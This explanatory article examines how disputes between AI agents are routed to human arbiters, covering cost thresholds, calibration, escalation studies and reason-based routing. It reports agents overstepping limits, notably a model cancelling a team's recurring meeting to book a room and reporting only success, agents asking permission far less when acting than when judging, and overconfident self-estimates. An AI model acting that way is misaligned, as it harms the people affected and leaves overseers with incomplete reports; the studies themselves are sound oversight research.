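# Human arbitration of disputes between AI agents: how cases are routed, what it improves and what it costs in attention

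## What does it mean for a person to settle disputes between AI agents?

In human arbitration of disputes between AI agents, several AI systems work on the same task and a person resolves any conflicts between their results. The need for it arises because developers now often run several models on a job, instead of putting one question to one model. They do this to divide the work, check it or vote on it, and the models do not always agree.

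An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, often using tools such as a search engine or a company's expense software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says an agent differs from a chatbot because it works in a loop. It makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the outcome and revises, until it has finished or needs a person. Anthropic's example is submitting expenses from a business trip. Claude reads a photo of each receipt, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, Claude may pause and ask whether it should look up the company's policy. An agent can also give parts of a job to subagents, which are other copies of the model working in parallel.

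A dispute is a case on which two or more agents give answers, verdicts or proposed actions that cannot all be accepted. For example, two subagents might read the same hotel bill, and one files the minibar charge under meals while the other rejects it as a private expense. A router, which may be a fixed rule, another model or a person, then determines whether the system settles the case automatically or sends it to a person. Sending a case to a person is called escalation, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases that are escalated. The person who decides escalated cases is the arbiter.

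A dispute can also end without an arbiter. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes three methods for agents on a power grid that propose conflicting actions: the agents negotiate in pairs, a mediator works towards a settlement, or a fixed procedure picks the outcome. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a single specialist critic can veto a result that all the other agents accept. The agents then redo the work, and the user never sees the rejected draft.

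### The research loop at Trip.com

The online travel platform Trip.com uses a vote first, with a person as backup. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a system that does research on the model that ranks the platform's search results. Agents propose a change to the ranking model, write the code, train the new version, analyse the result and start again. A single AI model handles routine work, such as writing code, reading logs and scheduling jobs. Two decisions get more care because more depends on them: which idea to try next, and whether to keep or revert a code change.

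For these decisions, three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) receive the same record of past results and the same options. Each answers without seeing the others' answers and adds a short rationale. The majority wins. If the models disagree on the direction to take, the voting rule routes the case to a human scientist, who arbitrates by reading the rationales and breaking the tie.

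One episode suggests how much such a decision can matter. The scientists' own design had improved on the older ranking model by 0.118 on the team's scale. The agents then merged several records of a user's behaviour into one long sequence, and the gain fell to 0.068. The loop next tested whether the learning rate, the size of the steps a model takes in training, was too high for the new design, even though reverting the merge was the obvious response to the lower score. With a lower rate the gain rose to 0.159, and after further changes to 0.201. Wu and Hsieh think a team running each experiment by hand might well have given up on the design. They do not report how the three models voted on this decision, and each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between versions mean little.

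Wu and Hsieh write that the scientist arbitrates on "a small fraction of calls", but they give no count and don't define a tie. Three votes on a two-way choice cannot tie, so either the scientist steps in only when the models vote for three different ideas, or the team also sends the scientist some two-to-one splits. If a plain majority rule settles every two-to-one split, the scientist may never see the dissenting model's objection. Wu and Hsieh see a related weakness in giving each model an equal vote. They say that since the release of Claude Fable 5, which they describe as widely regarded as the strongest model, two weaker models could outvote the best one on exactly the decisions the vote was designed for.

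The project measures progress by one number, the average of six scores for how well the model ranks the items that users went on to click or book, taken over seven days of data that the model has not seen. Wu and Hsieh write that this metric did more for the loop than any agent component, because both the AI and the scientist could verify whether a change had helped, so the loop could run without human approval of every step. Experiments can settle many arguments about a ranking model, but not most other things that agents might disagree about, so an arbiter at Trip.com has an unusually easy job.

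### Where the person stands

Systems differ considerably in when the person gets involved. In the simplest design, which Microsoft's Council feature uses, the person sees all the outputs and chooses. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), posted on the company's blog in March, explains that Council gives the same research question to one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Each writes a complete report, and a third model, the judge, summarises where the two agree, where they diverge and what only one of them found. The user then picks a report or combines them, according to Microsoft's support page, which still lists the feature as part of an early-access programme. There is effectively no router, since every question comes back to the person. The judge model still has some influence, because its summary directs the user's attention to certain differences.

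In a second design, a machine router selects which cases reach the person. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) gives full counts for one such system. It was used for the first stage of a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on a question. This stage involves reading thousands of abstracts and discarding the irrelevant ones. The system used GPT 4.0, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were at least two years old when the paper came out in June 2026. If all three models gave an abstract the same label, the label stood, and if not, a person decided.

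The rule settled 1,647 of 2,043 abstracts and escalated the other 396 (19%) to a research assistant, who classified them without seeing the models' labels. The 396 include 15 on which Gemini's content filter blocked an answer, so a missing verdict counted as a lack of agreement. In 120 cases the assistant disagreed with the majority of the models, which triggered a second level of escalation, to an expert on the subject.

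Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, built a similar router with newer models in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Mistral's mistral-large-latest screened abstracts independently, and the router queued disagreements and borderline cases for a human reader. Of 1,105 abstracts that had provisionally passed, the router kept 802 automatically and sent 303 to the reader, who rejected 223. The models in both projects each answered one prompt and used no tools, so they are agents only in a loose sense, but the routing works the same way for agents that do more. Routers can also use signals other than disagreement, such as a threshold on model confidence.

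In the third design, the person watches the work and decides when to step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on this from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to monitoring and intervening. Manual approval was the default at the time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, several plans have since switched to a mode in which the agent works for longer stretches without asking.

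These figures cover supervision in general, not disputes between agents specifically, and come from one company's product. They do show that agents as well as people can call for a decision. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which means the agent routed its own case to a person.

In practice, systems combine these designs. Trip.com's scientist receives the cases that the vote doesn't settle, and also interrupts the loop on intuition when a line of research looks unpromising.

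### What agents disagree about

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether an abstract describes the right kind of study. That question has a right answer, at least once the reviewers have agreed on their criteria, but such agreement can be hard to reach. When three people on Hilkenmeier and colleagues' team independently classified the first 249 abstracts, their agreement was only 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.82 after further training and a second batch. An arbiter who works from vague criteria will settle the case but may get it wrong.

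Disputes of value differ from disputes of fact because the agents may have the same facts and still rank the considerations differently. For example, if two agents are drafting a letter to a customer about a minor product fault, one may prioritize full disclosure and the other avoiding needless alarm. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values and tested twelve leading models on them. It found systematic differences in which values model families prioritized. It also found contradictions between principles inside model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. When two principles in the same document conflict, the arbiter cannot settle the dispute by looking up the rule and has to supply a preference. Because disputes of value have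 no answer key, experimenters can score an arbiter's accuracy only on disputes of fact.

Agents can also interfere with each other's work without disagreeing. In an example from *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent has just downloaded a large dataset when a second agent, trying to install a package, finds the disk full and empties the downloads folder. Both agents did what their users wanted, but the disk didn't have room for both tasks. *ClashBench* defines the ideal conduct in such cases as trying to finish without disturbing the other task and, if that is impossible, explaining the conflict and letting the user decide.

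In September 2026 Xie and colleagues reported tests of 17 models on 268 conflicts between an agent's task and one already under way, which was usually an ordinary program rather than a second agent. In 44.5% of runs the agent completed its own task and broke the existing one. Qwen3.8-Max, told to book a room for a client meeting, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it and reported only that the booking had gone through. The test set-up did not require agents to ask permission before acting, so the decision to refer a conflict to a person was left to the agent, which was a party to it.

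### What people hope for and what they pay

The most direct hope is that arbitration catches errors. If two agents give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, so a person who reviews the dispute may find a mistake. People also want someone to be answerable for the outcome, and the European Union's AI Act reflects this wish. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk AI systems must be designed to allow human oversight. The text of the article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes the power to disregard, override or reverse a system's output and to bring the system to a safe halt. The article is not specific to disputes, but without these powers an arbiter could only give advice.

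Another reason to have a person settle disputes is the hope that human values will guide the result. Anthropic observes that an agent can resolve many gaps in its plan by looking things up, but only the user can settle those that concern preference or intent. Wu and Hsieh make a similar case for what they call research taste. A scientist may prefer a more principled design that brings no immediate gain, while the agents tend to pursue the next improvement in the metric. They add that AI systems may acquire such taste in time.

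Human arbitration also causes delays and takes up people's attention. A case that waits for a person holds up whatever depends on it, and an agent that stops at every doubt loses most of the autonomy that made it useful. The human time and attention that escalated cases require is called the oversight load, and it can begin before the first dispute. Before their router handled any new cases, Hilkenmeier and colleagues had people classify 471 abstracts to test the models and rewrote their instructions to the first model 22 times. Wu and Hsieh expect the pressure to grow as agents reduce the effort needed for the rest of the work, until human review is the slowest part of the loop.

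The remaining drawback is harder to measure because it consists of cases that never reach the arbiter. Some conflicts go undetected. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe two subagents preparing figures for the same company, one assuming that the financial year ends in December and the other in March. The parent agent receives results that do not match and cannot see the assumptions behind them. In other cases the agents share an error, so there is no conflict to detect. Eicher and da Silva therefore warn that agreement between models is evidence of consistency, not accuracy. Trip.com's metric does not fully protect against errors either. The agent there sometimes wrote faulty code that raised the score, for example by unintentionally making the ranking model larger, and a person had to read the code to find out.

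## When should a case go to a person?

Escalating a case uses a person's time, and settling it automatically risks a mistake. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) weigh these for a single agent that has reached an answer and must either act on it or hand the decision to a human. The same calculation works for a dispute when applied to the answer the system would adopt without a person, such as the majority's.

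### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, c_l the cost of a review and c_w the cost of acting on a wrong answer. A review costs c_l whether or not the answer was right. Acting costs nothing if the answer is right and c_w if it is wrong, which comes to (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the threshold:

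p < 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose that checking a disputed expense claim takes $5 of an employee's time and that correcting a wrong decision costs $20. The threshold for acting without review is then 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the system's answer has a 70% chance of being right, acting on it costs 0.30 × $20 = $6 on average, which is more than the $5 review, so an employee should review the claim. At 80%, acting costs only $4 on average, so the system should go ahead. If a wrong decision cost $100, the threshold would rise to 95%.

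Both costs can change. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of OpenTable's customer-service agents, whose escalation thresholds can change when staffing is tight. An hour of the arbiter's time is worth more when more cases need it, so c_l goes up and the threshold comes down. The agent may also be able to look for the missing information itself. The paper shows that, once an agent has finished the rest of its work, whether it should search again or ask depends on how many searches have already failed.

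The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. An agent that overstates its chances by ten points will act on claims where its real chance is 65%, at an average cost of $7 when a review would have cost $5, while one that understates them will send people cases it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If two agents in a dispute are each 80% confident in incompatible answers, they cannot both be right 80% of the time on such cases, so the router needs a probability for the disputed case itself.

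### When the arbiter can be wrong

So far a review has always produced the right answer. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's set-up this is true by definition, because the right answer is whatever the human prefers. An arbiter who settles a dispute of fact has no such guarantee. If the arbiter is right with probability h, escalation costs c_l for the review plus (1 − h) × c_w for the arbiter's own mistakes. It is cheaper than acting when

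c_l + (1 − h) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w

which simplifies to

p < h − c_l/c_w

With an arbiter who is right 90% of the time, the threshold for the expense claim falls from 75% to 65%. Acting on the claim with a 70% chance of being right still costs $6 on average, but escalating it now costs $5 + 0.10 × $20 = $7. The system should therefore act on this claim itself, although it would have sent it to a perfect arbiter. With an arbiter who is right only 70% of the time, the threshold is 45%. When a dispute has just two possible answers, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so the system should never send such a dispute to this arbiter.

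Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, with the stronger model in the arbiter's place. In his example, an accuracy of 0.90 and a cost ratio of 0.15 give a threshold of 0.75. He also notes that the formula treats the stronger model as equally accurate on every case, when its accuracy would realistically fall on hard ones. The same must apply to people, so h should be the arbiter's accuracy on escalated cases, which are usually the hard ones.

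An agent that is good at deciding when to hand off a case would also notice when the other party is less capable than it is. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had access to a specialist model that was worse at astronomy questions than their own underlying model, and they rarely declined to use it.

In many systems, the person's opinion is added to the other evidence rather than replacing the system's answer. Consulting the person is then useful only if the opinion could change what the system does. Suppose a company blocks an expense claim only when the chance of fraud is above 50%. An arbiter whose opinion could move the estimate from 5% to 15% knows something the agents do not, but the company pays the claim either way. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) measure how much better the best action is, given the person's opinion, than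 the action the system would have taken without it. They prove that the average of this gain over all the opinions the person might give is exactly the value of asking.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using the image classifier DenseNet-121 and five radiologists looking for five conditions, which made 25 pairings of reader and condition. In all 25 pairings, when false alarms and misses were treated as equally bad, consulting a radiologist tended to be worth more on cases where the radiologist added more information. They then treated false alarms as five times as bad as misses, keeping the same images, classifier and readings. Under that weighting, the system should report a condition only if its probability is above 83%, and a radiologist's reading seldom moved the estimate across that line. In 18 of the 25 pairings, the estimated value of consulting fell to zero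 on every image. Even among the tenth of cases on which the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most, consulting had no estimated value in 97.4%. A router that sends the sharpest disagreements to a person can therefore waste most of that person's time if one kind of error is much worse than the other.

### How eight models make the choice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models behave when they choose whether to send a case to a person. They used two models from each of four families: Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

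Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. Because the hints covered a range of accuracies, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

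The thresholds were 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B they were above 100%. This is possible because the threshold comes from a straight line fitted to the model's choices, and for these two models the line still gives an escalation rate above 50% when the prediction is certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

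The prompt in these runs did not mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But under the cost rule, each threshold implies how much worse an error is than a review. A threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 91% if it costs about eleven times as much. A company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and kept its prompts would change its risk policy without anyone deciding to.

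The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in single conditions it was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

To test whether better prompts could fix the models' choices, the researchers set the cost of an error at four times that of a review and counted how often two of the models made the choice the cost rule requires.

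| What the model was given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only, reasoning off or minimal | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. With long reasoning alone, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and improved most with both.

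Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy figure from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The trained model chose correctly in nearly every test, including those on the film data, which it had not been trained on.

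However, the hint had included the one number that is hard to get, the model's chance of being right. Without it, accuracy on the hotel and loan data fell to about 84%. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate that chance, so it did the arithmetic correctly on a made-up figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates the model's ability, because it averages over several cost ratios, and when errors cost far more than reviews, almost any estimate leads to the right choice. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

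### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Asking agents for their chances of success does not solve the problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. In the expense example, 77% is just above the threshold, so the system would act. With a 78% failure rate, that would cost an average of 0.78 × $20 = $15.60, about three times the price of a review. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. Estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs.

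One explanation, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), is that an agent has an incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. More reasoning may not help. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, giving the agents more information improved their calibration, but more reasoning had virtually no effect on it.

Overconfident scores can still be useful for ranking cases, as *Uncertainty Decomposition* also found. A team that can review 50 cases a day only needs to know which 50 are the most doubtful. The agent can report 90% confidence when it should report 60%, as long as it reports 95% for the safer cases. A cost threshold compares the score with a fixed number, so the team must first recalibrate the scores by checking them against known outcomes and correcting them.

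Shaikh shows that if a system applies the threshold derived above to a flawed estimate of p, the extra cost per case is at most c_w times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. He concludes that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer router. In a simulation, he made a growing share of the junior model's failures look like successes. At 30%, overall accuracy had fallen from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate had also fallen, from 47% to 37%, because the disguised failures looked safe to keep, so a manager watching only that rate would have thought the system was improving.

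### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Statisticians studied the choice between answering and passing long before there were AI agents. In selective prediction, a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low, but the method doesn't consider what happens to the case next. Learning to defer also takes into account the person who receives the case. According to the short history in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented deferral in 2018 as a way to make a model and a person more accurate and fairer together. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) then gave a method for training one system both to predict and to defer, so that the model adapts to the particular expert who receives its cases.

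*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) restates the best deferral rule in their framework, which is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's. This is the rule for a fallible arbiter if review is assumed to take no time or attention. To apply it, the router needs good estimates of both the person's and the model's accuracy on each kind of case.

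A team with labelled data can set a threshold without treating the model's confidence as a true probability. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for AI judges, which are models that decide which of two texts is better. The team first picks a tolerance, such as disagreement with the human majority on at most 10% of the verdicts the system keeps. It then takes a few hundred cases with human verdicts (500 in the main experiments) and tests thresholds on them, starting with a very strict one such as 0.999.

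At each threshold the method counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases that pass. It then calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given that the sample is limited. If 5 of 100 verdicts disagree, this upper bound is about 9%, and the threshold passes. If 7 disagree, the observed rate is still under 10%, but the bound is above 11%, and the threshold fails. The method goes on loosening the threshold until the bound exceeds the tolerance, and keeps the last one that passed. In symbols, the guarantee is

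P(judge agrees with humans | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold and α the tolerance. The guarantee itself holds with probability 1 − δ, and Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%, so about one calibration in ten may miss the target.

The researchers built a cascade of three models from 2023 and 2024. Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5-turbo took the cases on which it was unsure, and GPT-4-turbo took what remained. If GPT-4-turbo was also unsure, the system abstained. In a human arbitration system, a person would then take over. On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It decided 55.7% of the cases, so a person would have had to decide the other 44%. Trusting GPT-4-turbo alone whenever its confidence was at least 90% decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42.0% of the splits.

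The system can decide more cases itself when its confidence score is more reliable. Jung and colleagues improved the score by prompting the judge several times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and measuring how much the simulated annotators agreed. For GPT-4-turbo on one benchmark, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to under 10.

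The guarantee covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong. It also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, although it held when the new texts came from models absent from the labelled set. Because it is an average over all the cases the system keeps, the system may be right much less than 90% of the time on those just above the threshold. By the cost rule, some of those cases might deserve a review.

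The cases the cascade left undecided were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with their own majority 81.5% of the time on these cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it decided. This supports the suspicion that arbiters are less accurate on escalated cases than on ordinary ones.

### Who should choose?

The user, the agent or a separate router can apply a threshold, but each lacks something needed to apply it well. Users know best how much a mistake would harm them, but they cannot watch everything. In Anthropic's data, even experienced Claude Code users interrupted it in only about 9% of turns. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with whether a decision was doubtful.

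Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out. Each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. A user would struggle to spot a questionable choice without reading all of this.

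The agent sees every step. In Anthropic's earlier data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval before an action. The data do not show how often the agent should have stopped but carried on.

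Agents may consult a person less often than their own judgments suggest they should. In an October 2026 test, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave short scenarios, such as clearing out a downloads folder, to ten models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-OSS series and the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. When a model only judged a proposed action, it could reply that the agent should ask the user first. When it did the same task with tools, it could stop and ask the user. All ten asked less often when acting than when judging. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

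The two settings differed in several ways, and Pochampally does not claim to know which difference caused the drop. For instance, the prompt in the tool tasks never mentioned permission. Still, a company that tests an agent by asking what it would do may get an answer much more cautious than the agent's actual behaviour.

The same models did far better with written rules. When a policy stated which actions needed approval, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the right choice in at least 97% of cases. This fits the fine-tuning result in *Act or Escalate?*: models can apply a clear rule to the facts, but do worse when they have to use their own judgement. If a company can say in advance which disputes need a person, such as any that involve deleting data, it should probably write that down rather than leave it to the agent's discretion.

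A separate router avoids relying on the agent's self-assessment alone. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict whether an AI moderator's verdict was right. Its inputs were the probabilities the moderator assigned to each verdict, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported that the evidence or the policy was unclear. With gpt-4o-mini moderating English texts, the router escalated 148 cases, compared with 331 using the best single signal. By the researchers' measure, the cost fell from $132 to $38. Results were mixed on a set of videos in 12 languages, with little or no saving for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 11B.

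The size of the saving depends on how errors are counted. The researchers' formula adds the cost of every error the router misses and also subtracts the cost of every error it catches, which counts errors twice. Counting only reviews and missed errors, their figures imply a cost of roughly $120 for the new router, more than $200 for the old single signal, and $127 for accepting the moderator's verdicts without review. The new router saves little compared with no review because a review here cost 64% as much as an error, so by the cost rule only verdicts with less than a 36% chance of being right were worth checking.

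Such a router also needs labelled cases to learn from, and once it is running, its new labels come only from the cases it escalates. If it keeps a case, nobody finds out whether a person would have improved the answer. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) therefore have the router ask for help on a small random share of the cases that look safe. The router uses the results to adjust its threshold, to limit how often the agent acts alone when help would have made a material difference. They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. In all four, the router asked for help far less often than the agent did when it chose for itself, and missed as few or fewer of the cases where help mattered. The drawback is that people spend some of their time on cases that did not seem to need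 them.

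## What can a router learn from how agents disagree?

The simplest signal a router can take from a dispute is the vote margin, the number of agents behind the leading answer minus the number behind the runner-up. A 5–0 vote has a margin of five, and a 3–2 vote has a margin of one. The router can accept answers with wide margins and escalate the rest. This method needs only the agents' votes, which is useful when their stated confidence is unreliable.

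Agents' votes give a router some information about errors. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on medical exam questions in English and Vietnamese. Three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, each answered every question three times, once as each of three medical specialists. In pairs of one question the system got right and one it got wrong, the specialists had agreed less on the one it got wrong 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the model and language. Ties counted as half, and chance would give 50%.

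Many cases have the same vote margin, because three votes can only be unanimous, split two to one or split three ways. If a team can review 50 cases a day and has 200 two-to-one splits, it can't use the margin to choose which 50 to review.

The margin also leaves out the agents' reasons. Suppose five agents vote 3–2 on each of two expense claims, so the margin is one in both cases. On the first claim, three agents read the total on a blurred receipt as $80 and two read it as $800. On the second, all five read the receipt correctly but disagree about whether the company should pay for a client's spouse at dinner. A sharper photo would settle the first dispute, but the second needs someone with the authority to interpret the policy.

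### Four states

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose that the router should compare the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts. Their application is content moderation, where an agent decides whether a platform should keep or remove a comment. Each agent also writes an explanation, and a separate language model converts each explanation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The router compares the lists pair by pair (ten pairs for five agents) and averages the results:

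S = average similarity of the explanations

A = largest share of agents voting for one verdict

The reasons count as similar if S reaches one threshold, and the verdicts count as agreeing if A reaches another. This gives four states, each with a default action.

| State | Reasons | Verdicts | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | Decide automatically |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | Decide automatically and keep the differing reasons |
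| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | Seek more context or run another round |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | Escalate to a person |

The last two rows contain the main idea. If agents describe a comment differently and reach different verdicts, they may not have understood it yet, so more information could help. If they describe it in much the same way and still disagree, they are probably giving different weights to the same considerations, which more information will not settle. Other rules can override these defaults. A high risk of harm or a legal requirement sends any case to a person. When the risk is low and a review would take a lot of attention, the system can settle even the second kind of disagreement itself.

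*When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, an earlier workshop version of Wawer and Chudziak's work, follows one comment through the whole process. Its writer complains that "these people have completely lost touch with reality" and accuses them of "destroying everything we built". Five copies of DeepSeek-V3 judge the comment, each with a prompt that stresses a different concern.

The harm-prevention agent votes to remove the comment because it dehumanises a group and presents it as a threat. The community-norms agent also votes to remove it, as hostile rhetoric. The context agent votes to keep it because it contains no slur and names no protected group. The free-expression and legal-standards agents also vote to keep it, as a political opinion with no direct threat. The vote is 3–2 to keep, so a simple majority rule would leave the comment up. But the explanations have an average similarity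 of 0.78, above the threshold of 0.72, so the router classifies the case as a convergent disagreement and sends it to a person.

The case also shows that the two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart. Nobody knows who "these people" are. If the preceding comments showed that the writer meant a company's board, the two agents that voted for removal might change their votes, and the dispute would have been about missing context. Wawer and Chudziak accept this in a later discussion of the same comment. They add that an agent may have produced its explanation to justify a verdict it had already reached, and say that their method cannot determine which account is correct.

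### How well the states predict human disagreement

Wawer and Chudziak tested the scheme on 600 social media comments that several people had rated for hate speech. They chose 200 comments with little disagreement among the raters, 200 with moderate disagreement and 200 with a lot. If the theory is right about what the states mean, people should disagree most about the comments in convergent disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak repeated the test in October with 1,000 comments and GPT-5.4-Nano (*Knowing When to Escalate*, 2026). The table shows human disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

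| State | Comments, first test | Human disagreement | Comments, second test | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent agreement | 118 | 0.351 | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent agreement | 24 | 0.638 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent disagreement | 382 | 0.751 | 635 | 0.73 |
| Convergent disagreement | 76 | 0.782 | 127 | 0.81 |

Both tests produced the predicted order, but most of the difference is between comments on which the agents agreed and comments on which they did not. In the first test, these groups averaged about 0.40 and 0.76, and the router could have separated them by counting votes, without reading any explanations. The averages for the two disagreement states were only 0.031 apart, and in the workshop version, whose figures differ slightly, this gap was not statistically significant. It widened to 0.08 in the second test. The scheme sends comments in one state to a person and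 those in the other back to the agents, although the people who rated the comments found both about equally contentious.

Human disagreement was 0.638 for convergent agreement, much closer to the disagreement states than to divergent agreement, even though convergent agreement is treated in the scheme as the safest state to automate. The samples are small, at 24 and 41 comments, but the pattern is the same in both tests. Possibly, five copies of one model can all miss what makes a comment contentious. When agents with different concerns reach the same verdict for different reasons, the comment is more likely to be easy. A cautious router would therefore automate divergent agreement first and check samples of convergent agreement.

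Wawer and Chudziak also measured how well the states pick out the 200 most contested comments. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are contested, and recall is the share of contested comments that the router flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The four states gave a precision of 0.401, a recall of 0.845 and an F1 of 0.548. A simpler signal, based only on how much the explanations differed, had an F1 of 0.503.

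These scores imply a heavy workload. A recall of 0.845 means that the router caught 169 of the 200 contested comments, and a precision of 0.401 means that it flagged about 420 comments to do so. People would have had to review 70% of the whole set, and about 250 of the comments they reviewed would not have been among the most contested. The simpler signal flagged about 527 comments and caught 183 of the contested ones, so using the four states would have saved about 106 reviews but missed 14 more contested comments. Sending every comment to a person would have given an F1 of 0.500, almost the same as the simpler signal's.

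The test did not measure the default policy, which sends only convergent disagreement straight to a person. Just 76 comments were in that state, but 420 were flagged, so many of the flagged comments must have come from divergent disagreement. If the router had escalated only the 76, it could have caught at most 38% of the contested comments.

In the second test, Wawer and Chudziak addressed some of these weaknesses by setting the thresholds on separate data and comparing the states with a measure based on the votes alone. The states had an F1 of 0.59, against 0.50 for the votes and 0.51 for differences between explanations. The advantage over differences between explanations was about the same with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3. But it disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt, so the explanations help the router only if the agents have been told to prioritize different things.

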